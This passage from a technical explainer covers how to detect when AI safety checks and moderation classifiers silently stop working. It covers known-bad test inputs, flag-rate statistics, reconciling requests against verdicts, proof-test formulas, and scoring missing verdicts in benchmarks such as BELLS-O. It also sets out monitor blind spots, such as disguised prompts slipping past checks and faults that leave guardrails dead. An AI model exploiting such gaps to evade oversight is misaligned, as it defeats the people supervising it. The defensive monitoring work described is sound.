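0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000.

Missing all three known-bad inputs is therefore strong evidence of a fault, but flagging one of the three is weaker evidence that the check is working properly. Suppose the check runs on two servers and one has crashed, so half of all requests go unexamined. Each known-bad input then has a 0.475 chance of being flagged, and the check still flags at least one of three in about 86% of tests.

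The team has to decide how many misses should raise an alarm:

| Alarm if the check misses | Working check | Check dead for half of requests | Check dead for all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three inputs | 0.01% | 14% | 100% |
| At least two | 0.7% | 54% | 100% |
| At least one | 14% | 89% | 100% |

Each percentage is the chance of an alarm for one combination of category, language and route. With 60 combinations and 180 known-bad inputs, a healthy product would average nine misses per run. If every miss raised an alarm, people would soon ignore the alarms.

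A second round of tests solves most of this problem. Whenever the check misses at least one of the three inputs, the test program sends ten more for that combination and raises an alarm if the check misses three or more of those ten. A working check would set off a false alarm for a given combination about once in 600 runs, or about once in ten runs across all 60 combinations. If the check didn't work half the time for a combination, the alarm would go off in about 86% of runs. When the check is working, the second round adds an average of about 86 requests per run.

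Detecting a rare fault takes many more requests. If a fault disables the check for 2% of requests, the chance of seeing it at least once in n requests is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which reaches 95% at n = 149. This assumes that the input always triggers a flag when the check works, as an exact blocklist word should, so a single miss reveals the fault.

If a healthy check flags the test inputs only 95% of the time, the fault lowers that rate to 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1%, so the team has to distinguish a 5% miss rate from a 6.9% one. A one-sided test against the known 5% rate needs about 1,140 inputs. On average, a healthy check would miss 57 of them and a faulty check about 79. An alarm set at 72 misses would go off by mistake in about 3% of tests on a healthy check and would catch the fault in about 80% of tests on a faulty one (the test's power).

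Reliable inputs therefore save a lot of work. Recording missing verdicts separately also saves work, because a fault that leaves no verdict then shows up on any message, even a harmless one, and ordinary traffic may supply 149 messages within minutes. The team needs the larger test only for faults that produce a false "clean".

These figures assume that faults affect requests at random. But a check that fails 2% of the time could be down for half an hour every night. It would catch all of a thousand test messages sent at noon, so spreading them over the day is a better test. Similarly, if one server in 50 is broken, messages sent over a single connection may all reach the same healthy server.

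If no test fails at all, the team can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. With 300 successful tests, the limit is the rate p at which such a perfect run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For other large numbers of tests, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same upper limit as the full calculation.

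### What a pass leaves open

Those limits apply only to the kind of input tested. Bhardwaj and colleagues damaged agents' finished work in 209 ways, and their repaired checks accepted none of the damaged versions. Using a slightly more cautious formula, they calculated that the checks would wrongly accept at most 1.8% of such versions. But they had used the same damaged work to guide the repairs. When they left the checks unchanged and damaged the work in new ways, the checks wrongly accepted 23.3% of the new versions.

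The same could easily happen with a safety check. If a team picks inputs because the check always flags them, it can use them to test whether the check is running, but not to estimate its recall. The security company Webroot similarly compares the EICAR file to the test button on a smoke detector, which doesn't test how good the detector is.

The list can also become too easy over time. If the team removes an input whenever the check stops flagging it, the tests will keep passing however much the check deteriorates. Before removing an input, the team should find out why the check missed it and record the reason for the removal.

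To measure recall, a team needs a separate set of texts, chosen without looking at the check's results. *CircleGuardBench*, a benchmark from a company that sells moderation models, includes disguised requests because obviously harmful prompts alone are an incomplete test. Waibl and colleagues made 6,406 disguised prompts from 720 plain ones, 100 of which were harmless. A team could disguise its own known-bad inputs in a similar way, but it should report those results separately. If a check flags all the plain versions but misses half of the disguised ones, it is running, but disguised inputs can easily get past it.

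Published guidance on testing safeguards is mostly about how well they resist misuse. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps to AI developers:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve.
2. Describe the safeguards.
3. Gather evidence that they are good enough.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

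A team can use the requirements from the first step to choose its known-bad inputs. For example, if the safeguards must stop people from using the model for cyberattacks, the list needs to include, for every route, at least one plain request for help with an attack.

For the third step, the institute suggests testing either the whole system or individual safeguards with fixed datasets and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Its summary of the steps doesn't include a separate test that each safeguard was running at the time. Without one, a red team attacking the whole system could credit a classifier that was switched off when the model had refused every request. Running a few known-bad and known-good inputs before and after each session would help prevent this mistake. If they give the wrong results, the developer should repeat the session, much as a laboratory withholds patients'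 results when its controls fail.

The mistake can also affect later decisions. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A safety case that relies on a classifier's test results also assumes that the classifier ran during the tests and runs in the deployed product. The institute recommends regular reassessment because people keep finding new jailbreaks, but an expired key or a software update can disable a check between assessments.

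## Noticing when a working check goes dead in production

In 2017, attackers spent 76 days inside the network of Equifax, an American credit bureau. The House Oversight Committee's *Equifax Report* (2018) describes how they found a file of unencrypted passwords and got into 48 databases. They sent 9,000 queries, 265 of which returned unencrypted personal data.

Equifax's device for monitoring this traffic needed a valid digital certificate to decrypt it. The certificate expired on January 31, 2016. The device then let traffic through by default, still encrypted, so the intrusion detectors couldn't analyse it. Equifax renewed the certificate on July 29, 2017, and immediately noticed suspicious traffic.

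The committee says the device was inactive for 19 months, although those two dates are just under 18 months apart. In its report on the breach, the US Government Accountability Office says the certificate expired only about ten months before the breach began. On either account, the device had stopped inspecting encrypted traffic months before the attack.

The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) counts over 300 expired certificates at the company, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains. Tech Monitor quotes Kevin Beaumont, who pointed out that 67 of Equifax's web applications couldn't have produced an intrusion alert for almost two years. He argued that a company needs a process for noticing when it gets no alerts at all.

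The other case is the blackout that spread across parts of the United States and Canada on August 14, 2003. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* found that the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, had failed shortly after 14:14. The software stalled on one alarm, and new data piled up behind it. The rest of the control system still collected correct measurements, but nothing drew the operators' attention to them.

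At 14:32, a neighbouring utility phoned to say that one of the lines between the two companies had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched trees and shut down. An operator first told the company's computer staff about the alarms at 15:42, about 25 minutes before the blackout began to spread.

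Both companies assumed that silence from their monitors meant nothing was wrong. But a monitor that reports only trouble is also silent when it has stopped working. FirstEnergy even trusted the silence over a phone call from someone with better information. To distinguish a failed check from one with nothing to report, a team needs a signal that a working check produces even when there is no trouble.

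### Watching the flag rate

The simplest signal is the flag rate, because even harmless traffic contains a few messages that a check will flag. Suppose a check normally flags 0.11% of requests, or 11 in 10,000. If it is working, the chance that it flags none of the next n requests is

(1 − 0.0011)ⁿ

If a working check flags 0.11% of requests, the chance that it flags none of 5,000 is about 0.4%, so a silence that long is strong evidence of a fault. But a route with only 200 requests a day takes 25 days to reach 5,000. Even a weaker standard, where a working check would have a 5% chance of staying silent, requires 2,722 requests, or about two weeks. As a rule of thumb, the number of requests needed to meet the 5% standard is 3 divided by the flag rate.

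A 5% standard also causes many false alarms if a program applies it continuously. The table below assumes the program counts requests since the last flag, raises an alarm when the count reaches a limit, and then restarts the count from zero. "False alarm" is the average time between alarms when the check is working.

| Limit (requests without a flag) | Chance with a working check | Route with 200 requests a day | Route with 100,000 requests a day |
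|---|---|---|---|
| 2,722 | 5% | Alarm after 14 days, false alarm every 3 months | Alarm after 39 minutes, false alarm every 4 hours |
| 6,276 | 0.1% | Alarm after 31 days, false alarm every 12 years | Alarm after 90 minutes, false alarm every 9 days |
| 12,553 | 0.0001% | Alarm after 63 days, almost no false alarms | Alarm after 3 hours, false alarm every 25 years |

The busy route can use the strictest limit and still detect a dead check within three hours. The quiet route has no good option, since it will either have a false alarm every three months or leave a dead check undetected for a month.

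These figures assume that flags arrive independently and at a steady rate, which is rarely true. One person may send 40 threats in an afternoon and then leave, so the gaps between flags are longer than the formula predicts. It's safer to set the limit above the longest gap in the past year's records, counting only periods when the team knows the check was working.

Partial faults are harder to detect. If a check stops working for half of all requests, a team that expects 5.5 flags in 5,000 requests will get about 2.75, but a working check produces two or fewer about 9% of the time. With 50,000 requests, the team expects 55 flags and gets about 27, which is too low to be chance. A failure in one category can also be hard to see in the total. If the self-harm classifier produces a tenth of all flags, losing it looks like ordinary variation. Counting each category separately solves this, but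 on the quiet route the self-harm count would need to stay at zero for about four and a half months to meet even the 5% standard.

### Counting requests against verdicts

A working check returns a verdict on every request, harmful or not. A team can therefore count the requests that reached the model, count the verdicts, and raise an alarm if the numbers differ. Accountants call this kind of comparison reconciliation. On each route, the following should hold:

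requests = flagged + clean + recorded as missing + unaccounted for

The third number counts calls for which the program logged a missing verdict, such as a timeout. It will rarely be zero, so the team needs an alarm for when it rises above its usual level. The last number should always be zero. Here is one day at the invented furniture shop, after it has repaired its phone app:

| Route | Requests | Flagged | Clean | Recorded as missing | Unaccounted for |
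|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 7,000 | 8 | 6,957 | 35 | 0 |
| Phone app | 2,000 | 2 | 1,988 | 10 | 0 |
| Voice | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

The shop had not yet tested its voice route. The zero in the "clean" column shows on the first day that the check never examined a recording. The zero flags alone would not worry anyone, since a working check would flag a voice message only about once every five days.

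Reconciliation is also fast. With 200 requests a day, a new request arrives about every seven minutes, and the first one without a verdict is enough to raise the alarm. Reconciliation doesn't need harmful content, and it works as well for rare categories as for common ones, provided that the program counts a verdict only if it includes a finding for each category.

A few details decide whether the counts mean anything:

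- The two counts need separate sources. If the gateway supplies both, a request that bypasses the gateway will be missing from both, and they will still match. The model provider's usage records are a better source for the number of requests.
- The program should match requests and verdicts by their identifiers. If it compares only totals, a retry that leaves two verdicts for one request can cancel out a request that has none.
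- The comparison has to wait a few minutes, because a request from 11:59 may get its verdict at 12:00.

Reconciliation can't detect a check that returns "clean" without having examined the right text. If a changed field name makes the program send the check empty strings, every request still gets a verdict. The team can catch this fault by logging a checksum, a short code computed from the text the check received, and comparing it with the checksum of the text that went to the model or the screen. This comparison won't catch a check that gets the right text but applies the wrong rules, because the checksums will still match.

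### Sending known-bad inputs on a schedule

The remaining signal comes from known-bad inputs, which the team can send through the live product at regular intervals. A working check flags them no matter what real users are doing. Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems have a formula for how often to test.

A valve that cuts off a gas pipe in an emergency may go unused for years, and if it rusts in place, it looks exactly like a working valve that nobody has needed. Operators therefore test it at intervals. IEC 61508, the international standard for such safety systems, calls this a proof test. For a system with a single channel, meaning no backup, the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the average probability that the system fails when someone needs it:

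PFD = (λDU + λDD) × tCE

Here λDU is the rate of dangerous faults that stay hidden until a test, and λDD is the rate of dangerous faults that the system detects by itself. The last factor, tCE, is the average time that the channel is down after a fault. According to Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, a detected fault keeps the channel down for the time to restoration. For a hidden fault in a single channel, the average downtime is half the test interval plus the repair time, because the fault is equally likely to occur at any moment between two tests and so goes undetected for half the interval on average.

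Silent faults in a safety check are hidden faults, so the rate of detected ones drops out. Writing λ for the rate of silent faults and T for the time between tests leaves

unprotected share of time ≈ λ × (T/2 + repair time)

The UK Health and Safety Executive's *Partial Proof Testing Example* uses a shorter version, λT/2, which assumes that repairs take little time compared with the test interval.

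Suppose a check suffers four silent faults a year and each takes four hours to repair once the team knows about it:

| Tests run every | λT/2 | With repairs | Time unprotected per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 16.7% | 16.8% | 61 days |
| Week | 3.8% | 4.0% | 15 days |
| Day | 0.55% | 0.73% | 2.7 days |
| Hour | 0.02% | 0.21% | 18 hours |
| Five minutes | 0.002% | 0.18% | 16 hours |

Going from weekly to hourly tests removes almost all of the unprotected time. Going from hourly tests to one every five minutes gains very little, because repairs account for 16 of the 18 unprotected hours that remain with hourly tests. The team would then do better to repair faults faster, or to have the product block requests as soon as a test fails, even if it normally fails open. The monthly figure is slightly too high because the formula doesn't account for the fact that a check that has stopped working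 can't stop working again before the next test. The exact value in place of λT/2 in that row would be about 15%.

### When the formula misleads

The formula assumes that every test reveals every hidden fault. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call this "overly optimistic for many applications" in industrial plants, where a realistic test may be impractical or dangerous. For tests that reveal only part of the faults, Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* gives a version with two terms:

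PFD = ½ × C × λ × T + ½ × (1 − C) × λ × L

C is the share of faults that the test can reveal, and L is the lifetime of the system, because the other faults stay hidden until then. A software team can use the time between thorough manual reviews as L. Suppose hourly tests reveal 90% of faults and a yearly review finds the rest. The first term is about 0.02%, but the second is 20% (about 18% if calculated exactly). Those hourly tests leave the product far less protected than weekly tests that reveal every fault. If a team already tests hourly, adding a missing language or route to the tests helps more than running them more often.

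Faults also have to arrive at a constant rate and last until a test finds them. If a check is down from 2:10 to 2:40 every night, a test on the hour will never find the gap. A test at a random minute of each hour has a 50% chance of finding it each night, and a less than 1% chance of missing it for a whole week.

Harmful requests are much more frequent than emergencies in a gas plant. HSE limits the formula to systems that have to act at most once a year, but the hypothetical product receives 100 harmful requests among its million each day. The result therefore gives the share of harmful requests that go unexamined rather than the probability of an accident, and only if those requests arrive evenly over time and the product fails open. With weekly tests and instant repairs, about 1,400 of the 36,500 harmful requests in a year would go unexamined, and with hourly tests about eight.

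Finally, the team has to know λ. RVS's *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* warns that the standard's average is mainly a hardware concept, built around fault detection, proof tests and repair times. A manufacturer can estimate λ by testing thousands of identical valves, but a team may have only two or three known outages to work from, and those leave out the silent ones nobody found. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing test schedules than for predicting downtime.

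The three methods detect different faults. On a route with 200 requests a day, they compare roughly as follows, with flag-rate monitoring at the 5% standard and known-bad inputs every hour:

| Fault | Flag rate | Reconciliation | Known-bad inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired key, so no verdicts | Two weeks | Minutes | Within an hour |
| Check receives empty text and returns "clean" | Two weeks | Never, without checksums | Within an hour |
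| Classifier for a tenth of the flags returns only "clean" | Over four months | Never | Within an hour, if a test covers that category |
| 2% of requests get no verdict | Practically never | About 6 hours | About 2 days |
| Check flags content but nothing blocks it | Never | Never | Within an hour, if the test reads the screen |

Testing with known-bad inputs finds the widest range of faults, but reconciliation is better for rare ones because it uses every real request as a test. Flag-rate monitoring is never the fastest here, but it takes almost no resources. On a busy route, it can also reveal a fault that the other two miss, such as a classifier that still flags the old test inputs but no longer flags most real threats.

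### Problems with test traffic

Hourly tests on the quiet route add 24 flags a day to an average of 0.22 real ones. If the team counts them together, the flag rate jumps from 0.11% to almost 11%. An alarm that goes off after a long gap between flags will never go off while the tests pass, even if the check no longer flags anything from real users. The team has to leave the tests out of its statistics.

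It's better to send test requests without a label, because the product may treat labelled requests differently. For example, a programmer who wants to keep tests off customers' bills might send labelled requests to another server, where the check still works. The test program can instead save each request's identifier in a separate list, which the program that calculates the statistics can use to remove the tests.

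A test can also take a special path because it sends the same text each time. If the product stores verdicts to avoid classifying the same text twice, the hourly test may get last week's verdict from storage while the classifier is down. Adding a different harmless sentence to the text each time prevents this.

An account that sends a violent threat every hour also looks like an abusive user. The product's own rules may suspend it, or the model provider may suspend the company's key, which would be much worse. A suspended test account can also make a broken check look healthy, because the product refuses every known-bad input. Known-good inputs would reveal the problem, because the product would refuse those too.

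The team can exempt the test account from suspension, but not from the check itself. It can also use the harmless invented word on the blocklist for the hourly tests and send the real threats only once a day, which costs less. Running the full set of 180 known-bad inputs every hour, to cover 60 combinations of category, language and route, would add 4,320 requests a day. Sending one blocklist word through each of the five routes every hour would add only 120, and it would still reveal an expired key or a broken connection within the hour. The team wouldn't detect a dead classifier until the daily run.

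### Alarms that fail along with the check

FirstEnergy could have set up its control system to raise an alarm when the alarm software itself failed, but it hadn't. When the main server failed at 14:41, its software, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Both servers sent automatic pages to the computer staff, who started repairs but didn't tell the operators. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling, with the pens drawing a flat line at the last valid measurement. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found no sign that anyone had noticed the flat lines.

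Monitoring for a safety check can fail in the same ways. If the test program runs on the same server as the gateway, one crash stops both the check and the tests, so no failed test appears. If the alarm goes through the same logging service as the verdicts, an outage there also stops the alarm. A dashboard can keep showing yesterday's flag rate after the data stops arriving, so it should display the age of its newest entry.

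The usual remedy is to reverse the signal, so that an alarm goes off when good news fails to arrive:

```
On the company's servers, every hour:
    run the known-bad and known-good tests
    if any test fails: call the person on duty
    if all of them pass: send "passed" to the timer

On a timer run by another supplier:
    if no "passed" arrives for two hours:
        call the person on duty
```

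If the test program crashes, loses its network connection or never starts after a reboot, the timer runs out. With hourly tests, the timer goes off an hour and a half after a crash on average, whereas a failed test reveals a fault after about half an hour. The timer could fail too, so someone should withhold a "passed" message once a month and see whether the phone rings.

People also switch alarms off and forget about them. On the day of the blackout, an analyst at MISO, which coordinated the grid in FirstEnergy's region, was fixing a program that estimated the state of the network. He turned off the trigger that ran it every five minutes, solved the problem, ran the program by hand and went to lunch without turning the trigger back on. His colleagues discovered this at about 14:40. Because of this and a second problem, the program and the analysis that depended on it were effectively out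 of service from 12:15 to 16:04. A team that mutes its safety alarms during maintenance should use a mute that expires automatically after an hour or two.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report from the body that oversees the grid's reliability, attributes the blackout to people's and organisations' decisions and failures to act, not to the failure of the alarm processor. At FirstEnergy, the computer staff were paged while the operators ran the grid, and for about an hour neither group had all the information. A safety check likewise needs a named person who has to respond to its alarm and has the authority to block traffic.

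### Retesting after every change

FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08. The startup diagnostics confirmed that the computer and all expected processes, including the alarm program, were running, so the staff believed they had fixed the server. But the alarm program was still frozen, and the staff didn't ask the control room whether alarms were arriving again.

Many software teams rely on health checks, in which a program checks every few seconds whether a service is running. A moderation service may well pass even when the key for its underlying model has expired. After a restart, the team should also send a known-bad input and confirm that the service flags it.

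The same applies to every new version of the product, the gateway or the check, to changed settings and to replaced keys. Suppose three of the four silent faults a year come from such changes, and the team runs its tests within ten minutes of each change. Those three faults then last about half an hour in total, not counting repairs. Only the fourth goes undetected until the next scheduled test, so with weekly tests the unprotected time falls from 14 days a year to about three and a half days.

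A supplier can replace a classifier or rename a field without telling its customers. A team can't retest after a change it doesn't know about, so it still needs the scheduled tests. Expiry dates, however, are known in advance. A script that lists every key and certificate due to expire within 30 days would have given Equifax about a month's warning, provided that someone was responsible for acting on it.

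### Estimating errors without reading the messages

Testing a check on known-bad inputs doesn't show how often it is wrong about real messages. Teams would normally measure that by having people read a sample of the traffic and judge each verdict, but privacy rules or contracts may forbid this. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, Microsoft, 2026) proposes using a second model to estimate whether each verdict is right.

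This second model, the correctness model, receives a text x and the guardrail's verdict ŷ, and estimates

P(y = ŷ | x, ŷ)

where y is the true label. In other words, it gives the probability that the verdict is correct. It needs no access to the inside of the guardrail, and it learns from public texts that people may read.

The researchers ran three openly available guardrails on about 46,500 texts from 13 public datasets and recorded which verdicts were wrong. To simulate the move to unfamiliar production traffic, they trained each correctness model on 12 datasets and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested on every dataset.

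The researchers gave GPT-5.4 written instructions and ten labelled examples in one design and fine-tuned smaller language models in another. A third design used a small neural network that takes only an embedding as input, which is a list of 3,072 numbers representing the meaning of a text. Because people can sometimes reconstruct a text from its embedding, the researchers also tested a version for stricter rules that forbid even automated access to the content. This version first removes personal data, then keeps only the sign of each number and adds random noise.

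The natural comparison is a model that calls every verdict correct. Its accuracy equals the guardrail's own, shown in the second column. The other columns show how often the best model of each design judged a verdict correctly, averaged over the datasets:

| Guardrail | Always "correct" | GPT-5.4 | Fine-tuned model | Embedding | Signs and noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 73% | 73% | 59% |
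| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 76% | 71% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 69% | 83% | 76% | 70% | 72% |

GPT-5.4 helped every guardrail and helped the weakest one most. But the best version for Qwen3Guard improved on the simple comparison in only six of the 13 datasets, and the strictest privacy setting removed most of the benefit.

A team can't average the estimated probabilities to get the guardrail's accuracy in production. Even the best-calibrated model was off by about 20 percentage points on average, so verdicts it rated 90% likely to be correct might be right only 70% of the time. GPT-5.4 isn't part of this comparison because its interface didn't return probabilities. The probabilities were more reliable for ranking verdicts. By keeping only the verdicts that the best models rated most likely to be correct, Faulkner and colleagues could retain 24% to 36% of all verdicts with an error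 rate of at most 10%. The error rate across all verdicts was roughly 33% to 44%. They suggest accepting the high-ranking verdicts and sending the others to a stronger automated judge, where privacy rules allow it.

Ordinary traffic would be a harder test because errors are much rarer. About a third or more of the verdicts in this experiment were wrong, whereas in the hypothetical product with a million requests a day, a guardrail with a recall of 0.95 misses only about five harmful ones. If a correctness model caught 70% of those misses but wrongly flagged just 1% of the correct verdicts, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms for three or four real errors. GPT-5.4 brought no improvement for Granite Guardian on two datasets, one of which was the harmless dataset, the one most like everyday messages.

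CorrectGuard also requires a verdict of flagged or clean, so it can't represent a missing one. If the surrounding software has already turned a missing verdict into "clean", the correctness model might classify the label on a plainly harmful text as wrong, and a cluster of such cases on one route would point to a dead check. Faulkner and colleagues didn't test this. Reconciliation would find many of the same faults with a simple count, without a model reading the messages.

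## Scoring a safety evaluation when verdicts are missing

Researchers who evaluate a safety check or a model know how many prompts they sent, so they can easily count the missing verdicts. A published percentage doesn't show whether they did. A detection rate of 95% on 1,000 prompts could be calculated from 1,000 verdicts or from 700.

During a safety evaluation, the check being tested may time out, or the model being tested may return an empty reply. Researchers often use another language model as a judge to label replies as safe or harmful, and the judge may refuse or write something that the scoring script can't read. If the script records all of these cases as "safe", a model looks safer than it is. A check looks worse than it is on harmful prompts, because a missing verdict counts as a miss, and better than it is on harmless prompts, because a missing verdict can't count as a false alarm.

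*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve defects in its own evaluation of how models respond to disguised requests. Six of the defects made the models look safer. In one, the script recorded "false" both when a model had failed to decode a request and when the test couldn't measure whether the model had decoded it. The researchers added a third value, like the "no verdict" result of a three-result parser. In another, they had adopted, tested and documented a screening step but never connected it to the program that ran the experiments.

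Zhang and colleagues doubt that this direction is a coincidence. A broken safety evaluation usually reports that no attack succeeded, and nobody has a reason to look for a bug when the result is good. One of their defects did exaggerate the danger, though, because their judge marked 61% to 70% of replies to plain, harmless prompts as successful jailbreaks.

### One check, three detection rates

Suppose researchers send a check 1,000 harmful prompts. It flags 893, calls 47 clean and gives no verdict on 60. They also send 1,000 harmless prompts, of which it flags 5, calls 935 clean and again gives no verdict on 60. The results depend on what the researchers do with the missing verdicts:

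| Missing verdicts | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 893 of 940, or 95.0% | 5 of 940, or 0.5% | How good is the check when it answers? |
| Counted as clean | 893 of 1,000, or 89.3% | 5 of 1,000, or 0.5% | What would it stop in a product that fails open? |
| Counted as flagged | 953 of 1,000, or 95.3% | 65 of 1,000, or 6.5% | What would it stop in a product that fails closed? |

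Dropping the missing verdicts gives the classifier's recall, here 95%, which is useful for comparing classifiers. A buyer also needs to know that the check returns a verdict only 94% of the time. A product that fails open would therefore stop 89.3% of harmful cases (0.94 × 0.95).

Researchers need to score missing verdicts the same way for harmful and harmless prompts. If they counted missing verdicts as catches for harmful prompts but dropped them for harmless ones, they could report 95.3% detection with 0.5% false alarms. A product that fails open wouldn't reach that detection rate, and one that fails closed would have 13 times as many false alarms.

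The researchers may instead want to know how the check would have judged all 1,000 harmful prompts if it had always answered. The data then give only bounds:

lowest possible rate = flagged / all prompts

highest possible rate = (flagged + missing) / all prompts

The bounds are 89.3% and 95.3%. Dropping the missing verdicts gives 95.0%, which is a good estimate only if the 60 prompts without verdicts resemble the others. If the check times out on long prompts and also judges long prompts badly, 95.0% is too high.

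A confidence interval accounts for chance in which prompts the researchers picked, but not for missing verdicts. For 893 of 940, the usual 95% interval is 93.4% to 96.2%, which excludes the lower bound of 89.3%. With ten times as many prompts in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about a third of its width, but the bounds would still be six points apart.

### What BELLS-O counts as a verdict

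The BELLS-O benchmark compares systems that moderate prompts and replies and detect jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions planted in text that a model processes). It measures detection, false alarms, speed and cost. Many of the systems are general-purpose models that must answer with a one-word label but don't always do so, so Waibl and colleagues needed rules for every other kind of answer.

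The table lists those rules and the number of each kind of reply in the jailbreak and prompt-injection tests, in which 19 systems each received 21,277 prompts.

| Reply from the system | How BELLS-O scores it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The provider blocks the prompt or the reply | Verdict of "harmful" | 9,017 |
| A written refusal instead of a label | No verdict, excluded | 5,228 |
| Cut off at the length limit before any label | No verdict, excluded | 2,795 |
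| Text that the script can't interpret | No verdict, excluded | 685 |
| An error from the provider | No verdict, excluded | 26 |
| No response at all | Left out | 44 |

A block counts as a verdict because the provider has reported a judgement about the content. Waibl and colleagues think the 44 missing responses were most likely safety rejections that their software failed to record. Leaving them out changed each system's rate by at most half a percentage point.

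The prompts behind the excluded replies weren't a random sample. Only 2% of the written refusals were on harmless prompts, compared with 41% of the replies that hit the length limit. A model that refuses to label a text has often detected the harm in it, so excluding its refusals can make it look worse at detecting harm than it is. With refusals excluded, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b detected 18.5 percentage points more jailbreaks than the smaller gpt-oss-20b. When Waibl and colleagues counted refusals as blocks, the gap shrank to 11.1 points.

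The score also depends on how blocks are counted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a false-alarm rate of 14.4% on harmless prompts in the jailbreak tests, but 3.5% without the blocks by Anthropic's own classifier. A company that uses the model as a check through Anthropic's API would see the higher rate. The lower rate is more relevant to a researcher who wants to know how the model itself labels text.

The saved jailbreak results don't record why each Claude reply stopped, so the researchers identified these blocks by their empty replies. That is reasonable, but it means they also counted any reply that was empty for another reason as a verdict of "harmful".

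BELLS-O has 47 configurations on the two moderation tests, each pairing one system with one test. Every prompt received a label in 32 of them. Another four had blocks but no missing verdicts, and 11 had missing verdicts. The missing share was below 1% in eight of those.

The exception was gpt-oss-20b, which gave no verdict on about 276 of the 1,400 prompts in the input test (19.7%). It detected about 62% of the harmful prompts on which it gave a verdict. If all 276 missing verdicts were on harmful prompts, counting them as misses would give a detection rate of about 46%, and counting them as catches would give about 71%. The number of missing verdicts varied between 260 and 299 across runs with identical settings. Waibl and colleagues call a system unusable if it declines a fifth of its traffic, however accurate it is on the rest.

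Changes in scoring code can move results as much as changes in a model. Waibl and colleagues compared their results with a run from about six months earlier and found that the detection rate of one system, ThinkGuard, had risen by 9.0 points on prompts and 9.5 on replies. They attribute the rise to the code that translates replies into verdicts. On the output test, gpt-oss-20b gained 7.0 points because the earlier run had scored written refusals as misses. Anyone comparing two editions of a benchmark should therefore check whether the scoring rules changed.

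### One model, three harmful rates

When researchers test a model rather than a safety check, they usually send it harmful requests and count how often it complies. Suppose a model receives 500 such requests and gives 40 harmful replies, 360 refusals and 100 empty replies.

| Empty replies | Harmful rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as safe | 40 of 500, or 8% | How often did this test produce a harmful reply that a user could read? |
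| Dropped | 40 of 400, or 10% | How often was a reply harmful when one arrived? |
| Counted as harmful | 140 of 500, or 28% | How bad could the model's own behaviour be? |

The right figure for each purpose depends on why the replies were empty. Suppose the logs record the provider's output filter as the cause of 70 empty replies, the researchers' length limit as the cause of 20, and no cause for the other 10.

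The 70 blocks are successes for the product, because no user would have seen those replies, but they aren't evidence that the model behaved well. The filter examined text the model had already written, and presumably blocked it for a reason. If nine in ten of the blocked replies were harmful, the model wrote at least 103 harmful replies, or 21% of 500. That's more than double the 10% you get by dropping the empty replies. If an input filter had stopped the prompts instead, the model would never have seen them, and the blocks would be no evidence of how it behaves.

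To measure the model alone, researchers need access to it without the filter. If the provider doesn't allow that, researchers can report the product's rate and give bounds for the model.

The 20 cut-off replies are a side effect of the test. The product may allow longer replies, so the researchers can't assume its users would have received nothing. Until they know more about these 20 and the 10 unexplained ones, the product's harmful rate could be from 8% to 14%.

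Rerunning the missing items can narrow the range. With a higher length limit, the 20 prompts whose replies were cut off might produce 2 harmful replies and 18 refusals. The test would then have 42 harmful replies, 378 refusals, 70 blocks and 10 unexplained empty replies, and the range for the product's harmful rate would shrink to between 8.4% and 10.4%. The researchers should decide in advance how many attempts each missing item gets, keep the first readable reply, and report how many items they reran. Retrying until they got a refusal would artificially lower the harmful rate.

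### Blank replies that nobody could explain

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) had the same problem, although it wasn't a safety evaluation. It tested 17 language models on 236 questions about language and literature. Of the 4,012 answers, 41 were blank, and the human assessors gave each blank answer a zero.

Six of the blanks came from Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. The records show three attempts at each of these questions, all without text, but don't include a reason. In a later run with reworded questions, Fable failed to answer 47 times out of 2,131, and the logs record content filtering for all 47. A filter may also have caused the six earlier blanks, but Foster and colleagues write that they couldn't confirm this. One of the six questions asked for a linguistic analysis of the invented sentence "precutatording aferts can be retrous", which contains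 no obvious harm.

A blank reply lowers the score on a knowledge test but raises it in a safety evaluation that counts blanks as safe. To find out later why a reply was blank, researchers need to save its status code, the reason it stopped, any error and the number of attempts, as well as its text.

In the later run, the ranking of two models also depended on how missing replies were scored. Mistral's Ministral 3 14B Reasoning produced no readable answer to 35.5% of the reworded questions. With those failures counted as zero, it scored 19.3%, against 27.9% for Ministral 3 14B Instruct. On the 199 questions for which it gave at least one usable answer, and with its failures left out, it scored 29.8%, against 28.3% for Instruct. Instruct is the better choice for a product, because the Reasoning model often produced nothing usable. The Reasoning model's small lead in the second comparison reflects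 only the quality of its usable answers.

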